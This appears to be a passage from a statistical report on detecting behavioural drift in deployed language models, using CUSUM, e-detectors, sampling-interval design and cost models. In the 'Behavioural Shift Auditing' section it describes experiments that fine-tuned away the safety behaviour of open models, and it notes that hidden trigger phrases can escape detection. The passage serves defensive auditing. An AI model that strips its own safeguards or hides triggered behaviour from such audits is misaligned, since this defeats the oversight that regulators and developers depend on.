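Convergence rates describe how estimators behave as records become very long, so an estimator with a good rate can still have large errors on short records. *Dependent Microstructure Noise and Integrated Volatility Estimation from High-Frequency Data* (2017) shows that, in finite samples, real price movement biases estimates of the noise, which then distorts the corrected volatility estimate. It therefore estimates noise and volatility in stages, using each to correct the other. With thirty runs, comparing average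 scores is safer than relying on successive corrections.

### When the noise changes with the service

The basic two-scales estimator assumes that noise is independent across observations. But run noise could be correlated from one hour to the next, perhaps because crowded servers stay crowded for several hours. If the correlation were 0.9 and the noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, neighbouring runs would share most of their noise, while runs a day apart would share little. The full-grid correction would therefore miss most of the noise in the daily differences. The estimate for an unchanged model would average 0.019, falsely indicating 14 points of movement.

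In a separate paper, Aït-Sahalia, Mykland and Zhang show that combining two time scales can still work when the noise is dependent. The usual adaptation makes the fast scale slower, so that the noise has time to fade between the observations being compared. A tester could do the same by comparing runs several hours apart, but would have fewer independent comparisons left.

A regular daily cycle causes the opposite error. With K = 24, differences within each sparse grid are between the same hour on different days, so the cycle cancels. Differences in the full record are between neighbouring hours, so the estimator counts part of the cycle as noise. A smooth cycle with a range of 14 points would lower the estimate by about 0.005, twice as much as the 5-point step raises it. Estimating such patterns takes many days of data. Christensen, Hounyo and Podolskij (2018), in *Is the diurnal pattern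 sufficient to explain intraday variation in volatility?*, allow both volatility and noise to vary with the time of day, but call this requirement an unavoidable limitation of their method.

The amount of noise also depends on the score. For 100 equally difficult questions, the noise variance is 0.0005 at a true rate of 95% and 0.0016 at 80%, so scores can become noisier as a model gets worse. Zhang and colleagues' estimator still works if the noise variance differs between periods, provided the economist corrects each period separately. The local-level model can use a different a² for each run.

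Very coarse scores are harder to handle. *Are volatility estimators robust with respect to modeling assumptions?* (Li and Mykland, 2007) found that the two-scales estimator works for many kinds of smooth noise but becomes less reliable under severe rounding. A small panel at a temperature of zero can have a similar problem. The model's probabilities may shift for weeks without changing any answer, and then several answers change at once.

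None of these corrections helps if the noise moves with the true behaviour. Andersen, Archakov and colleagues (2021), in *Local Mispricing and Microstructural Noise*, examined shares in the Nasdaq 100 and found that neighbouring price changes were about as likely to have the same sign as opposite signs. Independent noise would tend to produce opposite signs. They conclude that the noise often responds to news about the share's value, and that when it does, no method can separate the noise from the value without further assumptions about how they are related.

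A model service could behave in the same way: if a new version attracts more users, the extra load might lower scores on the day the weights change. Unlike an economist, who has only one price at each moment, a tester could measure the query noise by asking each question twice within a run. But the load would affect both answers, so repeating questions would not separate its effect from that of the new weights. A test for a shift in level would still detect the combined change, but finding its cause would take outside evidence, such as the provider's release notes or scores from the same version at a quieter time.

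## Setting an alarm that is checked at every run

A tester watching for a shift in level has to decide after every run whether to raise an alarm. Repeating an ordinary significance test makes a false alarm more likely, as with the weekly tests described earlier. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, thirty independent daily tests have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of producing at least one. A tester who keeps adding queries to one comparison until the result becomes significant has the same problem.

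The 79% figure assumes fresh data on both sides of every comparison. Testers usually compare each new run with one stored baseline, so all the tests share the baseline's error. If the baseline is a single run of the same size, the probability of at least one false alarm in thirty days falls to about 51%. The average number of false alarms stays at 1.5, because each test still has a 5% chance of one, but they are concentrated in fewer thirty-day periods. If the baseline is two standard errors too high, every later test has a 22% probability of a false alarm.

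Later runs do not correct an error in the baseline. Suppose a baseline of 100 questions gives 65% when the true rate is 60%. Later runs will look five points worse on average, and combining more of them will make the false decline look more certain. A baseline of 2,400 queries, or 24 daily runs of 100, reduces the baseline's standard error to one point.

Even with a perfect baseline, most alarm rules eventually go off by chance. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) shows that CUSUM is almost certain to do so, and gives this as the reason to limit the rate of false alarms instead of the probability of ever having one. The usual measure is the false-alarm interval, the average time between alarms when nothing has changed, which quality engineers call the average run length. Independent daily tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have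 a false-alarm interval of 20 days. To extend it to a year, the tester has to lower that chance to 1/365, or 0.27%.

### Shewhart charts, moving averages and CUSUM

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions a day and the model's true rate is 60%, so each day's score has a standard error of 4.9 points. The tester knows the baseline exactly, wants to catch a lasting fall to 55%, and accepts one false alarm a year.

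A Shewhart chart, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s, uses only the latest score. The tester raises an alarm if

score < baseline − L × standard error.

One false alarm a year requires an L of 2.78, which puts the limit at 46.4%. After a fall to 55%, each score has only a 4% chance of being below that limit, so detection takes 25 days on average. After a fall to 40%, the first run catches the change about 90% of the time. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that this kind of rule maximises the chance of catching a change on the run where it first appears, but loses information by ignoring earlier scores. Chauvin and colleagues used a very strict limit of 12 standard deviations above the running mean.

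An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) includes earlier scores but gives them steadily less weight:

new average = λ × new score + (1 − λ) × old average.

This is the Kalman filter's update with a fixed gain λ. The tester raises an alarm when the average crosses a limit. With λ = 1, the rule is a Shewhart chart. With λ = 0.2, the average's standard deviation settles at 1.6 points here, which is √(λ/(2 − λ)), or a third, of a single score's. Five runs after a five-point fall, the average has typically moved 3.4 points, about twice its standard deviation. A smaller λ helps detect small, lasting changes but slows the response to large ones.

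CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence for a particular change. The evidence from each run is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the score would be after the change with how probable it would be before. For scores that roughly follow a normal distribution, the update is

evidence = (size of fall / noise variance) × (midpoint − score)

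new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + evidence).

In the example, the midpoint between 60% and 55% is 57.5%, and each point below it adds 0.208 to the total. The tester raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Resetting at zero prevents a long run of good scores from hiding a later fall. Here is an example with a threshold of 5.3, in which the model's true rate falls to 55% just before day 4:

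| Day | Score | Evidence | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | −0.94 | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | +0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 61% | −0.73 | 0 |
| 4 | 54% | +0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 57% | +0.10 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 50% | +1.56 | 2.40 |
| 7 | 59% | −0.31 | 2.08 |
| 8 | 53% | +0.94 | 3.02 |
| 9 | 55% | +0.52 | 3.54 |
| 10 | 51% | +1.35 | 4.90 |
| 11 | 54% | +0.73 | 5.63 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the eighth run after the fall. None of the scores is low enough to trigger the Shewhart chart.

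### Choosing the threshold

The false-alarm interval and the detection delay both depend on the threshold, and are easy to calculate if the tester treats the evidence as Brownian motion, a continuous random movement. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, gives formulas equivalent to

false-alarm interval = (e^h − h − 1) / I

detection delay = (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / I.

The delay is the average when the total is at zero at the moment of the change, which is the worst case. I is the information per day:

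I = δ² / (2 × query variance) × queries per day,

where δ is the size of the change. For a fall from 60% to 55% at 100 queries a day, I is 0.05²/(2 × 0.24) × 100, or 0.52. A false-alarm interval of 365 days requires e^h − h − 1 to equal 190, so h is about 5.3. The average delay is then 4.3/0.52, or about 8 days, a third of the Shewhart chart's 25.

The false-alarm interval grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it, so raising h makes false alarms much rarer with little added delay. Going from one false alarm a year to one every two years adds only 1.3 days to the delay. The table below covers other sizes of fall. Its last column gives the delay if the tester has set up CUSUM for a five-point fall but the real fall is a different size.

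| Real fall | I | Threshold for one false alarm a year | Delay if CUSUM is set for this fall | Delay if CUSUM is set for five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2.08 | 6.6 | 2.7 days | 3.2 days |
| 5 points | 0.52 | 5.3 | 8 days | 8 days |
| 2.5 points | 0.13 | 4.0 | 23 days | 27 days |
| 1 point | 0.021 | 2.4 | 71 days | 105 days |

These formulas assume that the tester watches the total continuously. With one run a day, the total jumps past the threshold instead of just touching it, which has the same effect as a higher threshold. With a standard correction for this, a threshold of 5.3 is estimated to give one false alarm about every three years and a delay of 10 or 11 days. Lowering the threshold to about 4.1 restores the intended rate of one false alarm a year and the intended delay of 8 days. A tester can check the threshold by simulating a few thousand years of daily scores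 from an unchanged model.

An error in the baseline has a larger effect. If the stored baseline is one point too high, the Brownian formula gives about 105 days between false alarms instead of 365. If it is one point too low, false alarms become very rare, but a five-point fall takes 12 days to detect instead of 8.

A threshold that works for one model may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned alarm rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models in long conversations with deliberate drift. CUSUM on one score detected the drift in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on another score detected it in 11 Llama and 16 Gemma conversations, but raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. Ordinary conversations had no stable period to use as a baseline,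 because performance began to decline at the first turn.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page had no proof that CUSUM was the best rule. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden took all rules with at least a given false-alarm interval and compared their average delays in the worst case, when the change time and the scores before the change are the least favourable. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, he showed that CUSUM's delay approaches the best possible as the required false-alarm interval grows towards infinity. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for any false-alarm interval.

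The basic result assumes that observations are independent, that the tester knows their distribution both before and after the change, and that the change is sudden and lasting. A tester who has estimated the baseline and guessed the size of the change does not know these distributions exactly. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) adds that minimising the average delay may be the wrong aim for a short fault if an alarm is of little use once the fault has ended. For such faults, the tester needs a high probability of an alarm while the fault lasts.

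Some statisticians consider Lorden's worst case too pessimistic. A common alternative, due to Moshe Pollak, also uses the least favourable change time but averages over the scores before it. Moustakides replies that Pollak's measure assumes the change time is unrelated to earlier observations, which is often false. For example, a provider might modify a model because it has been giving bad answers, and those answers could also affect a tester's scores.

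### Betting against an unchanged model

Another approach lets the tester stop at any time without raising the probability of a false alarm. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that a model's success rate has fallen from 60% to 55%. Each correct answer from the model multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.55/0.60, or about 0.917, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.45/0.40, or 1.125. If the true rate is still 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 0.917 + 0.4 × 1.125 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain.

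Statisticians call such a record of wealth an e-process. It starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If nothing has changed, the wealth averages at most 1 whenever the tester stops, and Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%, however many times the tester looks. If the rate has fallen to 55%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 580 queries.

This gambler is slow to detect a change that comes late. The logarithm of the wealth is CUSUM's total without the reset at zero, so it falls by about 0.5 a day while the model is unchanged. If the model changed after 100 days, the gambler would need more than 100 further days to recover the losses and reach 20.

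*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new gambler at every observation. The tester tracks either the wealth of the richest gambler, which generalises CUSUM, or the total wealth of all the gamblers. Raising an alarm when the tracked wealth reaches 365 guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least 365 runs. The guarantee holds for a finite record and needs no simulation or complete model of the noise. For scores with known limits, such as 0 and 1, the tester only has to specify which average scores count as normal.

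The guarantee lengthens the delay. For daily runs in the five-point example, a CUSUM-style e-detector would use a threshold of ln 365, or 5.9, instead of the calibrated 4.1, which would raise the average delay from about 8 days to about 12. The longer delay is reasonable if the tester does not trust the noise model behind the lower threshold.

### Behavioural Shift Auditing

Richter and colleagues applied betting to language models in a method for what they call behavioural shift auditing. They designed it for developers who want to check the side effects of further training, and for regulators who can reach a certified model only through an API. It works as follows:

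1. The tester sends a new prompt to both the original model and the current one.
2. A scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1.
3. A small neural network, trained only on earlier scores, turns each rating into a number between −q and q, where q is less than one half.
4. The tester multiplies the wealth by (1 + the original model's number − the current model's number) / e^ε.
5. If the wealth reaches 20, the tester concludes, at a 5% false-alarm probability, that the behaviour has changed. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores too, and the tester sends another prompt.

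If the models behave identically, the two numbers cancel on average, so the wealth is not expected to grow. If the models differ, the network gradually learns which scores have become more or less common. It can therefore detect a change in the spread of the scores even if the average stays the same.

The tolerance ε lets the tester ignore small changes, and setting it to zero makes any change count. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference between their scores that any allowed network could produce. For models no further apart than ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1.

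In the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues trained away the safety behaviour of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, saving ten versions of each model during training. They compared every version with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts and a tolerance of zero. The test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further away. To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself using different random seeds. Over 24 comparisons of up to 4,000 prompts, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

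They also compared the betting test with a conventional Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, repeated after every 25 prompts. In 24 comparisons per model, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised false alarms in 8.3% for two of the models and none for the third, while the betting test raised them in 4.2% for one model and none for the others. That is four false alarms against one, a difference that could easily be chance. The betting test's mathematical guarantee is a much stronger reason to use it than this experiment is.

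To test the tolerance, Richter and colleagues trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of tasks that mostly had nothing to do with safety. All five became more toxic. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a version built to refuse less. With ε set to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing sampling settings such as temperature, the test detected all five versions every time within 4,000 prompts. It detected each version less often as ε approached that version's estimated distance from the original.

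The translation experiment set ε at 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 8B with and without worked examples in its prompt. The test then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model. Aya averaged 0.30 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and Llama averaged 0.17. The test detected the difference after only 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 trials. With larger models, worked examples improved Llama 3 70B so much that ε rose to 0.0604. The test then found no significant difference between Llama 3 70B and Aya 23 35B in ten trials of up to 600 prompts, although Aya averaged 0.12 and Llama 0.08.

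Hundreds of prompts were therefore often sufficient, but the subtlest changes took up to 2,000 prompts to detect or were missed. Each prompt also needs an answer from the original model, so a regulator who expects that model to become unavailable has to collect its answers in advance. The regulator cannot reuse those answers at every run, as a frozen panel allows, because the network would already have trained on them.

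The tolerance ε is also hard to interpret. Richter and colleagues found that the estimated distance for heavily altered versions kept rising as they used more data, so a value of ε has no fixed meaning in percentage points. The tolerance also makes late changes harder to detect. Even if the network makes no bets, dividing by e^0.0038 for each of 1,000 prompts reduces the wealth to about a 45th of its starting value. To monitor a model indefinitely, a tester would need to add restarts like those in an e-detector. The method can also miss very isolated changes, such as behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger phrase that ordinary prompts do not contain.

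### When the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM's false-alarm interval does not depend on the real change. A wrong guess about the size of that change only lengthens the detection delay, often not by much, as the earlier table shows. But a CUSUM set to detect falls cannot detect an improvement, so the tester needs a second total for rises.

Xie and colleagues describe two ways to avoid guessing the size of a change in advance. A generalised likelihood ratio rule compares every possible size and start date and uses the best-fitting combination, while a mixture rule averages over possible sizes. Neither can generally be updated from a single running total, but this matters little for a few hundred runs. Both rely on a statistical model of the scores. Shin and colleagues apply mixtures to e-detectors, which keeps the guaranteed false-alarm interval without such a model.

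Sometimes the tester doesn't know what kind of change to look for. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler revise its guess after every observation, for example by asking a language model to suggest what has changed. They tested this on notes that an AI scribe drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known model update. Their adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than monitors with fixed measures. The method estimates normal behaviour from a calibration set, so its false-alarm guarantee is exact only as that set becomes very large, though 30 examples were enough in their experiments. Because the method monitors live use rather than a frozen panel, a change in what the doctors do could also set off an alarm.

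### When noise persists between runs

Persistent run noise makes several low scores in a row more likely, and CUSUM counts them as evidence of a fall. In the earlier example, run noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and a day-to-day correlation of 0.5. Suppose a tester measures the total variance correctly but assumes the daily scores are independent, and sets the threshold for one false alarm a year. With 100 queries a day, the tester would get one about every 140 days. With 1,000 queries a day, false alarms would come every few weeks, because run noise makes up most of the variance.

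The tester can allow for correlation between runs by replacing the variance of single runs with the variance of long averages, which includes the correlation. With 100 queries a day, this raises the delay in detecting a five-point fall from about 9 days to 11. CUSUM can also use the probability of each score given the earlier ones, and Xie and colleagues report that this version is close to optimal for long false-alarm intervals under certain conditions. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends thinking about deployed models in this way, because conversations, tools and user feedback make successive observations dependent. Both corrections need an estimate of the correlation from the calibration runs.

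E-detectors work even when scores depend on one another, provided that the expected score, given everything seen so far, stays within the range the tester has called normal. A crowded server that lowers scores for several days can break this condition. Widening the normal range, for example to include anything above 57%, restores the false-alarm guarantee if the noise stays within the new range, but it makes small real falls undetectable. Richter and colleagues ran their models on their own hardware, so their false-alarm results do not show how well the test would work with the run noise of a commercial service.

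### When the tester tracks many behaviours

If each of twenty behaviours has one false alarm a year, the tester gets twenty false alarms a year. To reduce the total to one, the tester has to limit each behaviour to one false alarm every twenty years. In the five-point example, this raises h from 5.3 to 8.2 and the delay from 8 days to 14.

A tester may also want to limit the share of reported changes that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no rule with a finite false-alarm interval can do this at every possible stopping time. If nothing has changed and the tester stops at the first alarm, every reported change is false, however late the alarm came. The paper proposes limiting the error divided by the expected monitoring time instead. A tester who expects to monitor for a year and accepts an expected false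 share of 10% would set the limit at 0.1/365 per day. This also guarantees an average of at least ten years before the first alarm if nothing changes.

One of their rules combines e-detectors so that evidence for several changes lowers the threshold for each. If a tester tracks twenty behaviours and only one changes, detecting it takes twenty times the evidence it would take if tracked alone, but if five change together, each needs four times as much. The behaviours need not be independent, so the rule suits model updates that affect many at once. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that another method of limiting the share of alarms that are false raises its threshold over time, so late changes can take a long time to detect.

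Behavioural Shift Auditing can put several scores into one network and test them together, provided the prompts can reveal all the behaviours. The 5% limit then covers the whole set, but an alarm does not identify which behaviour changed, and all the behaviours must share one tolerance. For separate tolerances, Richter and colleagues suggest parallel tests with a stricter limit on each. With twenty behaviours and an overall limit of 5%, each test would have to reach a wealth of 400 instead of 20.

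## Dividing a fixed budget between run size and frequency

A tester with a budget of 100 queries a day could send 25 every six hours, 100 every day, 700 every week or 3,000 every 30 days. The best choice depends on how much noise the queries in a run share, how much overhead each run adds, and how long the tester can let a large fault go unnoticed.

### The same queries at different intervals

If query noise is the only noise, the number of queries per day is the only part of the schedule that affects the CUSUM delay formula. For a fall from 60% to 55% and one false alarm a year, the formula gives a delay of about 8 days for all four schedules. Unlike the formula, the table allows for evidence that arrives in batches and a change that happens at a random moment. Every row uses an average of 100 queries a day, a CUSUM set to detect a five-point fall, and a threshold that gives one false alarm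 a year.

| Schedule | Average delay, 5-point fall | Average delay, 20-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 queries every 6 hours | 7 days | 1 day |
| 100 every day | 7 days | 1 day |
| 700 every week | 6 days | 3.5 days |
| 1,400 every two weeks | 7 days | 7 days |
| 3,000 every 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |

For the five-point fall, intervals of up to two weeks make little difference to the detection delay. Weekly runs detect the fall slightly sooner, because the first run after the change comes after 3.5 days on average but includes a full week's queries. Beyond two weeks, almost all of the delay is time spent waiting for the next run, which averages half an interval. For the 20-point fall, waiting makes up most of the delay at much shorter intervals. Small frequent runs therefore detect large changes much sooner, with little loss on small ones.

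This holds only for rules that accumulate evidence. A Shewhart chart uses only the latest run's scores, so small runs make it very slow to detect small changes. A lecture exercise from the University of São Paulo fixes the rate at eight measurements an hour and the false-alarm interval at 500 hours. If the process shifts by one standard deviation of a single measurement, the average delay before detection is about 12.8 hours with two measurements every 15 minutes and 1.3 hours with 16 every two hours. For a shift three times as large, the smaller, more frequent runs are faster, with an average delay of about 12 minutes compared with one hour.

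Reynolds and Stoumbos (2004), in *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources*, compared ways of grouping measurements at a fixed sampling rate for Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts, considering lasting shifts, short-lived shifts and steady drifts. Overall, single measurements taken as often as possible worked best, with either an EWMA or a CUSUM. The best Shewhart chart used larger samples, but it was worse in almost every respect except simplicity. A textbook passage quoted in JMP's *Example of CUSUM Chart with Subgroups* likewise advises grouping measurements for CUSUM only if that makes them cheaper or there is another good reason.

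### Adding run noise

Run noise is a further reason to split the budget, because a larger run does not reduce it. If it is independent from run to run, the information per day becomes

I = (size of fall)² × queries per day / (2 × (query variance + run size × run-noise variance)).

With a query variance of 0.24 and run noise of 2 points, each query in a run of 100 provides 86% as much information as it would without run noise. This falls to 71% in a run of 250 and 38% in a run of 1,000.

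The next table applies the delay formula to a five-point fall with one false alarm a year. Each delay starts at the change, which comes just after a run, when the CUSUM total is zero. The three right-hand columns differ in how long the run noise lasts.

| Schedule | Independent in every run | Same all day, new each day | Correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries once a day | 9.3 days | 9.3 days | 11.2 days |
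| 25 queries four times a day | 8.5 days | 9.3 days | 11.1 days |
| 1,000 queries once a day | 2.9 days | 2.9 days | 5.5 days |
| 250 queries four times a day | 1.7 days | 2.9 days | 5.4 days |

Splitting 100 queries into four runs shortens the detection delay by less than a day, because query noise makes up most of the variance at that size. Splitting 1,000 queries cuts the delay from 2.9 days to 1.7 if the run noise is independent between runs, but doesn't shorten it if the noise lasts all day.

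A tester who wrongly assumes that runs are independent also gets far more false alarms. If the tester sets the threshold for four independent runs a day but the same noise affects all four, false alarms will come about every three weeks instead of once a year. Calibration should therefore include several runs on the same day as well as runs on different days.

When a tester splits a frozen panel across four runs, one run may get harder questions than the others and score lower even though the model is unchanged. The tester can account for this by keeping the four parts fixed and comparing each part with its own baseline.

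### When every run has a fixed cost

Some costs do not depend on the number of queries. Someone may have to start the run, prepare a test environment for an AI agent, or look through the results. Suppose these costs equal the price of f queries. Maximising the information per dollar then gives a run size of

n = √(f × query variance / run-noise variance).

In the example, the query variance is 600 times the run-noise variance. If a run's fixed cost equals the price of 100 queries, the best run size is √(100 × 600), or about 245 queries. The table assumes a daily budget equal to the price of 1,000 queries.

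| Runs a day | Queries in each run | Delay, 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 3.0 days |
| 3 | 233 | 2.2 days |
| 4 | 150 | 2.3 days |
| 8 | 25 | 4.9 days |

Three or four runs a day are almost equally good, but with eight runs, fixed costs use 80% of the budget. The formula assumes that noise is independent between runs. If the noise lasts all day, running more than once a day adds fixed costs without averaging out that noise, although it can still help catch short faults.

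### Duncan's economic design

The calculation so far takes the budget as given. In 1956 the statistician A. J. Duncan proposed choosing the sample size, interval and alarm limits together to minimise the total cost of sampling, false alarms and undetected faults. Murthy and Rambabu (1997), in *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts*, call this the first fully economic model of a control chart and develop it further. They assume that faults of a known size occur randomly at rate λ, that each run raises a false alarm with probability α, and that each run after a fault detects it with probability p.

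Leaving out small terms and costs that do not depend on the interval h, the cost per day is

(a + bn + αY) / h + λM × h × (1/p − 1/2).

The first part is the cost of testing. Here a is the fixed cost of a run, b the price of a query, n the run size and Y the cost of a false alarm. The second part is the cost of late detection, where M is the loss from each day of undetected change and h × (1/p − 1/2) is the average delay. The total is lowest at

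h = √[(a + bn + αY) / (λM(1/p − 1/2))].

Suppose a run costs $5 to start plus 2 cents for each of 500 queries, and has a 1% chance of a false alarm that costs $300. Its expected cost is then $18. If changes come 0.86 times a year, each undetected day costs $500, and a run has a 90% chance of detecting a change (p), the best interval is 5 days. That detection rate is realistic for a fall of about eight points. Running weekly instead would raise the combined cost of testing and undetected changes by only 6%.

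Because of the square root, the tester does not need precise figures. If an undetected day really costs $2,000, the best interval falls only to 2.5 days. But the interval should change when the provider's behaviour does. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), a Virginia Tech thesis, uses Duncan's model to link the interval to the current rate of disturbances and proposes a procedure for switching intervals. In the example, if the provider started changing its model every month, the best interval would fall from 5 days to about 1.3.

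The tester can also choose the run size and alarm limit by calculating the best interval for many combinations of the two and keeping the cheapest. *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts* (Goel, Jain and Wu, 1968) solves Duncan's version of the problem with an explicit equation for the interval and an implicit one for the sample size and limits.

Murthy and Rambabu applied their version to two iron foundries and compared it with a conventional plan of sampling 30 castings an hour with limits at three standard deviations.

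| | Castings per sample | Interval | Limits | Cost per hour | Conventional plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 28 | 1.33 hours | 2.14 standard deviations | 175.33 rupees | 204.20 rupees |
| Second case | 32 | 0.39 hours | 2.41 standard deviations | 78.75 rupees | 119.29 rupees |

The savings of 14% and 34% are estimates from the cost model, which used some assumed inputs, not measured reductions in the foundries' spending. In both cases the best limits were narrower than the conventional ones, because missed faults cost more than false alarms.

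Duncan's model has two main weaknesses for monitoring AI models. It treats each run as a separate test, so it undervalues small runs, whose evidence a CUSUM could combine. It also requires an estimate of the financial cost of each day of undetected change. A company may be able to estimate this from lost sales, but a regulator concerned about harmful advice may not.

### Changing the interval after each score

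A tester can also use the latest score to decide when to run the next test. In *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals*, Reynolds, Amin and colleagues (1988) proposed sampling again soon after a sample close to the alarm limit and waiting longer after one close to the target. They found this substantially more efficient than sampling at fixed intervals.

For the daily Shewhart chart with 100 queries a run, varying the interval between runs cuts the time to detect a five-point fall from about 25 days to about 13. The tester runs again after 6 hours if the score is below 60%, and after 42 hours otherwise. While the model is unchanged, about half the scores fall on each side, so the tester still averages one run a day and one false alarm a year. After the fall, about 84% of the scores that do not raise an alarm are below 60%, so the tester makes about two runs a day.

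The variable schedule takes slightly longer to detect a 20-point fall, about 0.8 days instead of 0.6. This is because the first run after the fall usually detects it, and a fall at a random time is more likely to land in a long interval. *A robustness study of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* (Amin and Miller, 1993) likewise describes the method as more efficient for all but very large shifts.

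*Variable sampling interval control charts* (1987) reports considerable gains from varying the interval for CUSUM charts as well as Shewhart charts, and recommends using only two interval lengths to keep the method simple. Frequent switching between intervals can still be inconvenient. *The switching behaviour of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* proposes rules based on several successive scores, which reduce the number of switches and also improve efficiency.

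Persistent run noise weakens the method, because a run six hours after a low score may reach the same crowded servers and score low again. *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using variable sampling schemes* studies a process with persistent variation plus independent random error, much like run noise plus query noise. Its schemes restrict the extra sampling to fixed times and vary either the interval or the number of samples. On average, they detected shifts faster than ordinary fixed sampling. A tester could similarly run at the same time each day and send 400 queries instead of 100 after a low score, though the larger run would reduce only the query noise.

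### Skipping runs after reassuring scores

Engineers who design battery-powered sensors have a similar problem, because each observation uses energy and most observations come before anything has changed. In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011) minimise the average delay in detecting a change, subject to limits on the probability of a false alarm and on the average number of observations before the change. They assume that the change has the same probability of happening at each step until it happens.

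Under their rule, the tester tracks the probability that the change has already occurred. While this probability is below a lower threshold, the tester skips observations, and it rises slightly with each skip because a change could have happened in the meantime. The tester resumes observing once the probability reaches the lower threshold and raises an alarm if it passes an upper one. In most practical cases, the tester can set the upper threshold from the false-alarm limit and the lower one from the observation budget.

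Banerjee and Veeravalli simulated a change of one standard deviation, about the size of a five-point fall in a run of 100 queries. Skipping observations reduced the number taken before the change by up to 25%, with almost no extra delay in detecting the change. Accepting a 10% longer delay increased the reduction to as much as 70%. The rule also clearly outperformed skipping half the observations at random.

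The 10% figure is probably too optimistic for a typical tester. The simulations allowed only a 1 in 10,000 probability of an alarm before the change, which makes the detection delay long. A tester who accepts one false alarm a year has a shorter delay, so a few extra days are a much larger share of it.

The original rule requires an estimate of how often changes occur. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) removes this requirement with a version of CUSUM called DE-CuSum. When the total falls below zero, DE-CuSum skips observations and raises the total by a fixed amount μ per step until it returns to zero. Stronger evidence that nothing has changed therefore produces a longer break, up to a maximum set by a limit on how far the total can fall.

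Suppose μ is 0.2 and the total cannot fall below −1. If the total is at zero and a daily run of 100 queries scores 58%, the run adds −0.10 and the tester skips one day. A score of 65% would add −1.56, but the total stops at −1, so the tester skips five days. A rough calculation suggests that this schedule would use about a third as many runs as daily testing before a change. With the threshold reset to give one false alarm a year, it would take about 10 days on average to detect a five-point fall, compared with 7 for daily runs. Regular runs every three days would use about the same number of queries but take about 15 days.

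Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that DE-CuSum approaches the best possible detection delay as false alarms become very rare, but their result assumes independent observations with known distributions and a lasting change. A good score today is no evidence against a fault that starts tomorrow and ends before the next test. If the tester needs to catch faults that last four days, the cap should allow at most three skipped days in a row.

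### Fixed hours, random hours and the daily cycle

Running at the same hour each day keeps a daily cycle from affecting comparisons between runs, but it hides faults that depend on how busy the service is. If heavy load lowers scores for three hours every afternoon, a daily run at 2 a.m. will never detect the drop. A run at a random time each day has a 1/8 chance of falling in the affected hours, and over two weeks there is an 85% chance that at least one run will.

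Sampling at random times of day adds the daily cycle to the noise. If a smooth cycle has a range of 4 points from peak to trough, it adds 0.0002 to the variance of each run's score. With one run of 1,000 queries a day and independent run noise, the delay in detecting a five-point fall rises from 2.9 days to 3.6. A range of 14 points, which Tschisgale and Wulff reported on weak evidence, would raise the delay to about 10 days.

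Random timing also makes the gaps between runs uneven, and a change is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one. With one run at a random moment in each day, the average wait for the first run after a change is 14 hours, compared with 12 hours for evenly spaced daily runs. If runs still average one a day but are equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one took place, the average wait is 24 hours.

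With three runs a day, a tester can avoid most of this noise by starting the first at a new random time each day between midnight and 8 a.m. and the others 8 and 16 hours later. A smooth 24-hour cycle then cancels out in the day's average, and runs can still fall at any hour. With only one run a day, the tester can estimate the usual effect of each hour from past scores and subtract it.

Regular intervals slightly longer than a day are a poor compromise. Runs every 25 hours take 25 days to cover every hour of the day, so a daily cycle appears as a slow wave that looks like drift. Engineers call this aliasing, where observations are too far apart and a fast cycle looks like a slower one.

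### What irregular trade times do to estimates

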